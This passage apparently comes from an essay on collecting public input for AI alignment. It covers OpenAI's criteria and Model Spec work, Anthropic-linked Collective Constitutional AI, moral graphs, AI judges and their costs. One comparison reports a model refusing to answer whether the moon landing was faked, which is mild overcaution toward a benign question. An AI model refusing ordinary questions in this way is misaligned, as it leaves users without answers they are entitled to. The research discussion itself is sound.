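Making the criteria compatible can remove the disagreement the project set out to record. In one prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. On average, participants wanted the response to state a clear moral objection, but they also wanted a neutral tone with no scolding. The short version of the criteria omits both. It says only that the response should warn about legal risks, challenge the stereotype, make the business case for women leaders, and not encourage men-only advertising.

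The scoring rule also favors people who write in their own criteria. In the full version, a criterion's weight is its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Only the person who wrote in a criterion rates it, so one person who gives their own criterion a 10 has as much influence as 16 people who give another criterion an average of 5.

The criteria predict people's choices only moderately well, so people's stated reasons reflect some of their preferences but leave a lot out. On the original responses, scores from the full version ordered 61% of pairs the same way as the participants' combined ranking, and scores from the short version 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. In a follow-up, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts, and the figures rose to 75% and 76%. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because one of the three new responses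 to each prompt was an AI rewrite meant to meet more of the criteria. Scores matched individual choices in the follow-up a little over 60% of the time.

Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to compare five GPT-5 models, and they present the criteria mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research. Researchers can also use a criterion to score responses from later models, whereas a preference label applies only to the two responses an annotator saw.

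OpenAI had already used the same participants' answers to revise its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses according to the Spec and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Researchers and an AI model then looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce disagreement. A researcher who read participants' explanations noticed that they wanted the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated search had missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt, and nobody asked the participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant.

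### From a public vote to a training signal

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked people for general rules instead of criteria for particular prompts. They worked with Anthropic, whose Constitutional AI method trains a model on comparisons that another model makes by applying written principles. The public's statements became training data in five steps:

1. A sample of 1,002 American adults voted on proposed rules for a chatbot. After 30 votes, they could add rules of their own.
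2. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything the training couldn't achieve, which cut 1,127 statements to 275.
3. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other.
4. Researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723, merged similar ones and turned them into instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
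5. A language model used these principles to choose between pairs of responses, and the researchers trained a new model on its choices. Labels from people still taught the model to be helpful.

To pass, a statement needed the agreement of about 85% of each group. One with 95% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller would score 0.67 and fail. This requirement is stricter than majority rule, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it a kind of majority rule. It protects each group from rules it dislikes, but it also lets each group block rules that matter to the other.

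Huang and colleagues compared the model trained on the public's principles with one that differed only in using Anthropic's own constitution. The two did about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and evaluators found them about equally helpful. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Evaluators rated it slightly worse on harmlessness, equivalent to losing about 53% of comparisons. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer.

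On opinion polls, the public's model matched every political group's views 2 to 3 points less closely than the other model did. The researchers think this is because the public's model declined to give opinions more often, following the public's rules about impartiality. People may want a chatbot to behave differently from themselves, so a model can follow their principles without matching their opinions.

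### Moral graphs

Broad agreement is easier to reach on vague statements. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, point out that the public process had endorsed rules like "The AI should always do the right thing". They tried to get more specific answers from 500 Americans.

Each participant picked one of three questions, such as what a chatbot should say to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A GPT-4 interviewer asked what the participant would pay attention to when answering it. If someone replied with a slogan like "Abortion is murder", the interviewer could ask about a choice from their own life or about someone they admired. It then listed what the participant pays attention to on a "values card", which the participant could edit. One card lists whether the chatbot can help the girl find people with more life experience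 to talk to. About 97% of participants got a card.

GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers chose the winning values with PageRank, the method Google devised for ranking web pages. If people judge value A wiser than B and value C wiser than A, the support for A also raises C's score.

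A developer could turn the graph into a training signal by finding the winning card for each situation and having a model choose the response that fits it better. Klingefjord and colleagues leave this step to future work, but they demonstrated the idea by having GPT-4 look up suitable cards during a conversation and follow them.

About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% considered the graph fair even if their own value didn't win. A value from someone who had considered an abortion rose in the PageRank results as more people took part, though it fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This is an encouraging example of a group recognizing relevant experience, but it is only one example. OpenAI funded the work, according to *OpenAI x DFT*, the team's own account of the trial.

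The stories are the weakest part because the researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants who said yes may have been partly swayed by good storytelling. Showing other participants a story that runs in the opposite direction would help test this. Participants were also about as likely to endorse cards written for other questions (38.3%) as cards written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply widely, but the same result would be likely if the cards were still rather general.

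### What changes when AI applies the principles

A single AI model can apply written principles to millions of comparisons without getting tired, and can redo those comparisons if someone changes a principle. The principles are also easier for the public to inspect and debate than annotators' choices, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues. But people who read the principles can't see how the model interprets them.

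Applying a principle uniformly, like majority voting, can make a disputed question look nearly settled. If 70% of people would call response A more respectful than B, a reward model trained on their labels would score A about 0.8 higher than B. If the labels came from an AI judge that applied the majority's interpretation of "respectful" 99% of the time, the gap would be 4.6.

OpenAI acknowledges that the interpretation of the Spec depends on which model does the ranking. The company had also trained its ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how the model handled cases the Spec didn't settle.

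This approach also divides the work. In the public constitution project, participants proposed rules without seeing examples of how a model would behave, and never reviewed the comparisons the AI judge made using those rules. The AI judge's task is also a kind of microtask, because in the standard method it gets one pair of responses and one principle drawn from the list. If 70% of the principles favor answering a question and 30% favor refusing, the labels will split 70–30, although nobody chose that trade-off. Huang and colleagues say that such conflicts need much more human input. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) that the public should also have a say in which labels developers collect and how they collect them.

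### What it costs to ask for more

Asking for reasons takes time. At 35 minutes per view, getting one person's view of each of the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's ranking data would take 19,250 hours, which is roughly a year of full-time work for ten people. A large company could afford that, but getting ten views of each prompt would take a hundred people a year.

Representative groups are also harder to recruit. Ye and colleagues deliberately chose students who were likely to already have views on alignment. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because earlier trials that included them had produced poor data. These are sensible ways to get thoughtful answers, but they leave out many people whom chatbots will affect.

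Facilitators influence the answers too. The public constitution project began with 21 example rules from the researchers, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. In pilots without examples, participants were often confused and proposed rules that training couldn't implement, so some guidance was probably necessary. The researchers also merged similar rules, so each idea counted once no matter how many people had proposed it.

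A principle may still not settle a case, for the same reasons that any written guideline leaves annotators some discretion. Klingefjord and colleagues gave Claude 2.1 a conversation with a parent whose child refused to take Ritalin, and asked which principle applied. At one point it picked the one that favors the response "most supportive and encouraging of life, liberty, and personal security", which could support either the parent or the child. More specific principles help. *C3AI* (2025) cites research in which a few general principles made an assistant fairly harmless, but specific ones gave finer control over its behavior. It also notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a trained model follows each principle in its constitution.

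### Where isolated choices work better

People can often recognize what they like before they can describe it. One poet in Ye and colleagues' study had to read many AI-written poems before she could say what bothered her about them. For humor, tone and style, choosing between two responses is quicker than writing a rule, and probably more accurate. Similarly, the lawyers judged documents better as a whole than by scoring them against rubrics.

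Quick choices can also keep up with a model that changes every week, and they give an interviewer or a persuasive story less chance to influence the answer. But answering quickly doesn't make a preference that someone invents on the spot any more stable.

Choices between responses are also a good test of the principles, and Hitzig and colleagues used rankings this way in their follow-up. People might vote for a rule that a chatbot should admit uncertainty, then keep choosing the response that sounds certain. A developer who had collected only the votes or only the choices wouldn't know about the conflict, and so couldn't ask people about it.
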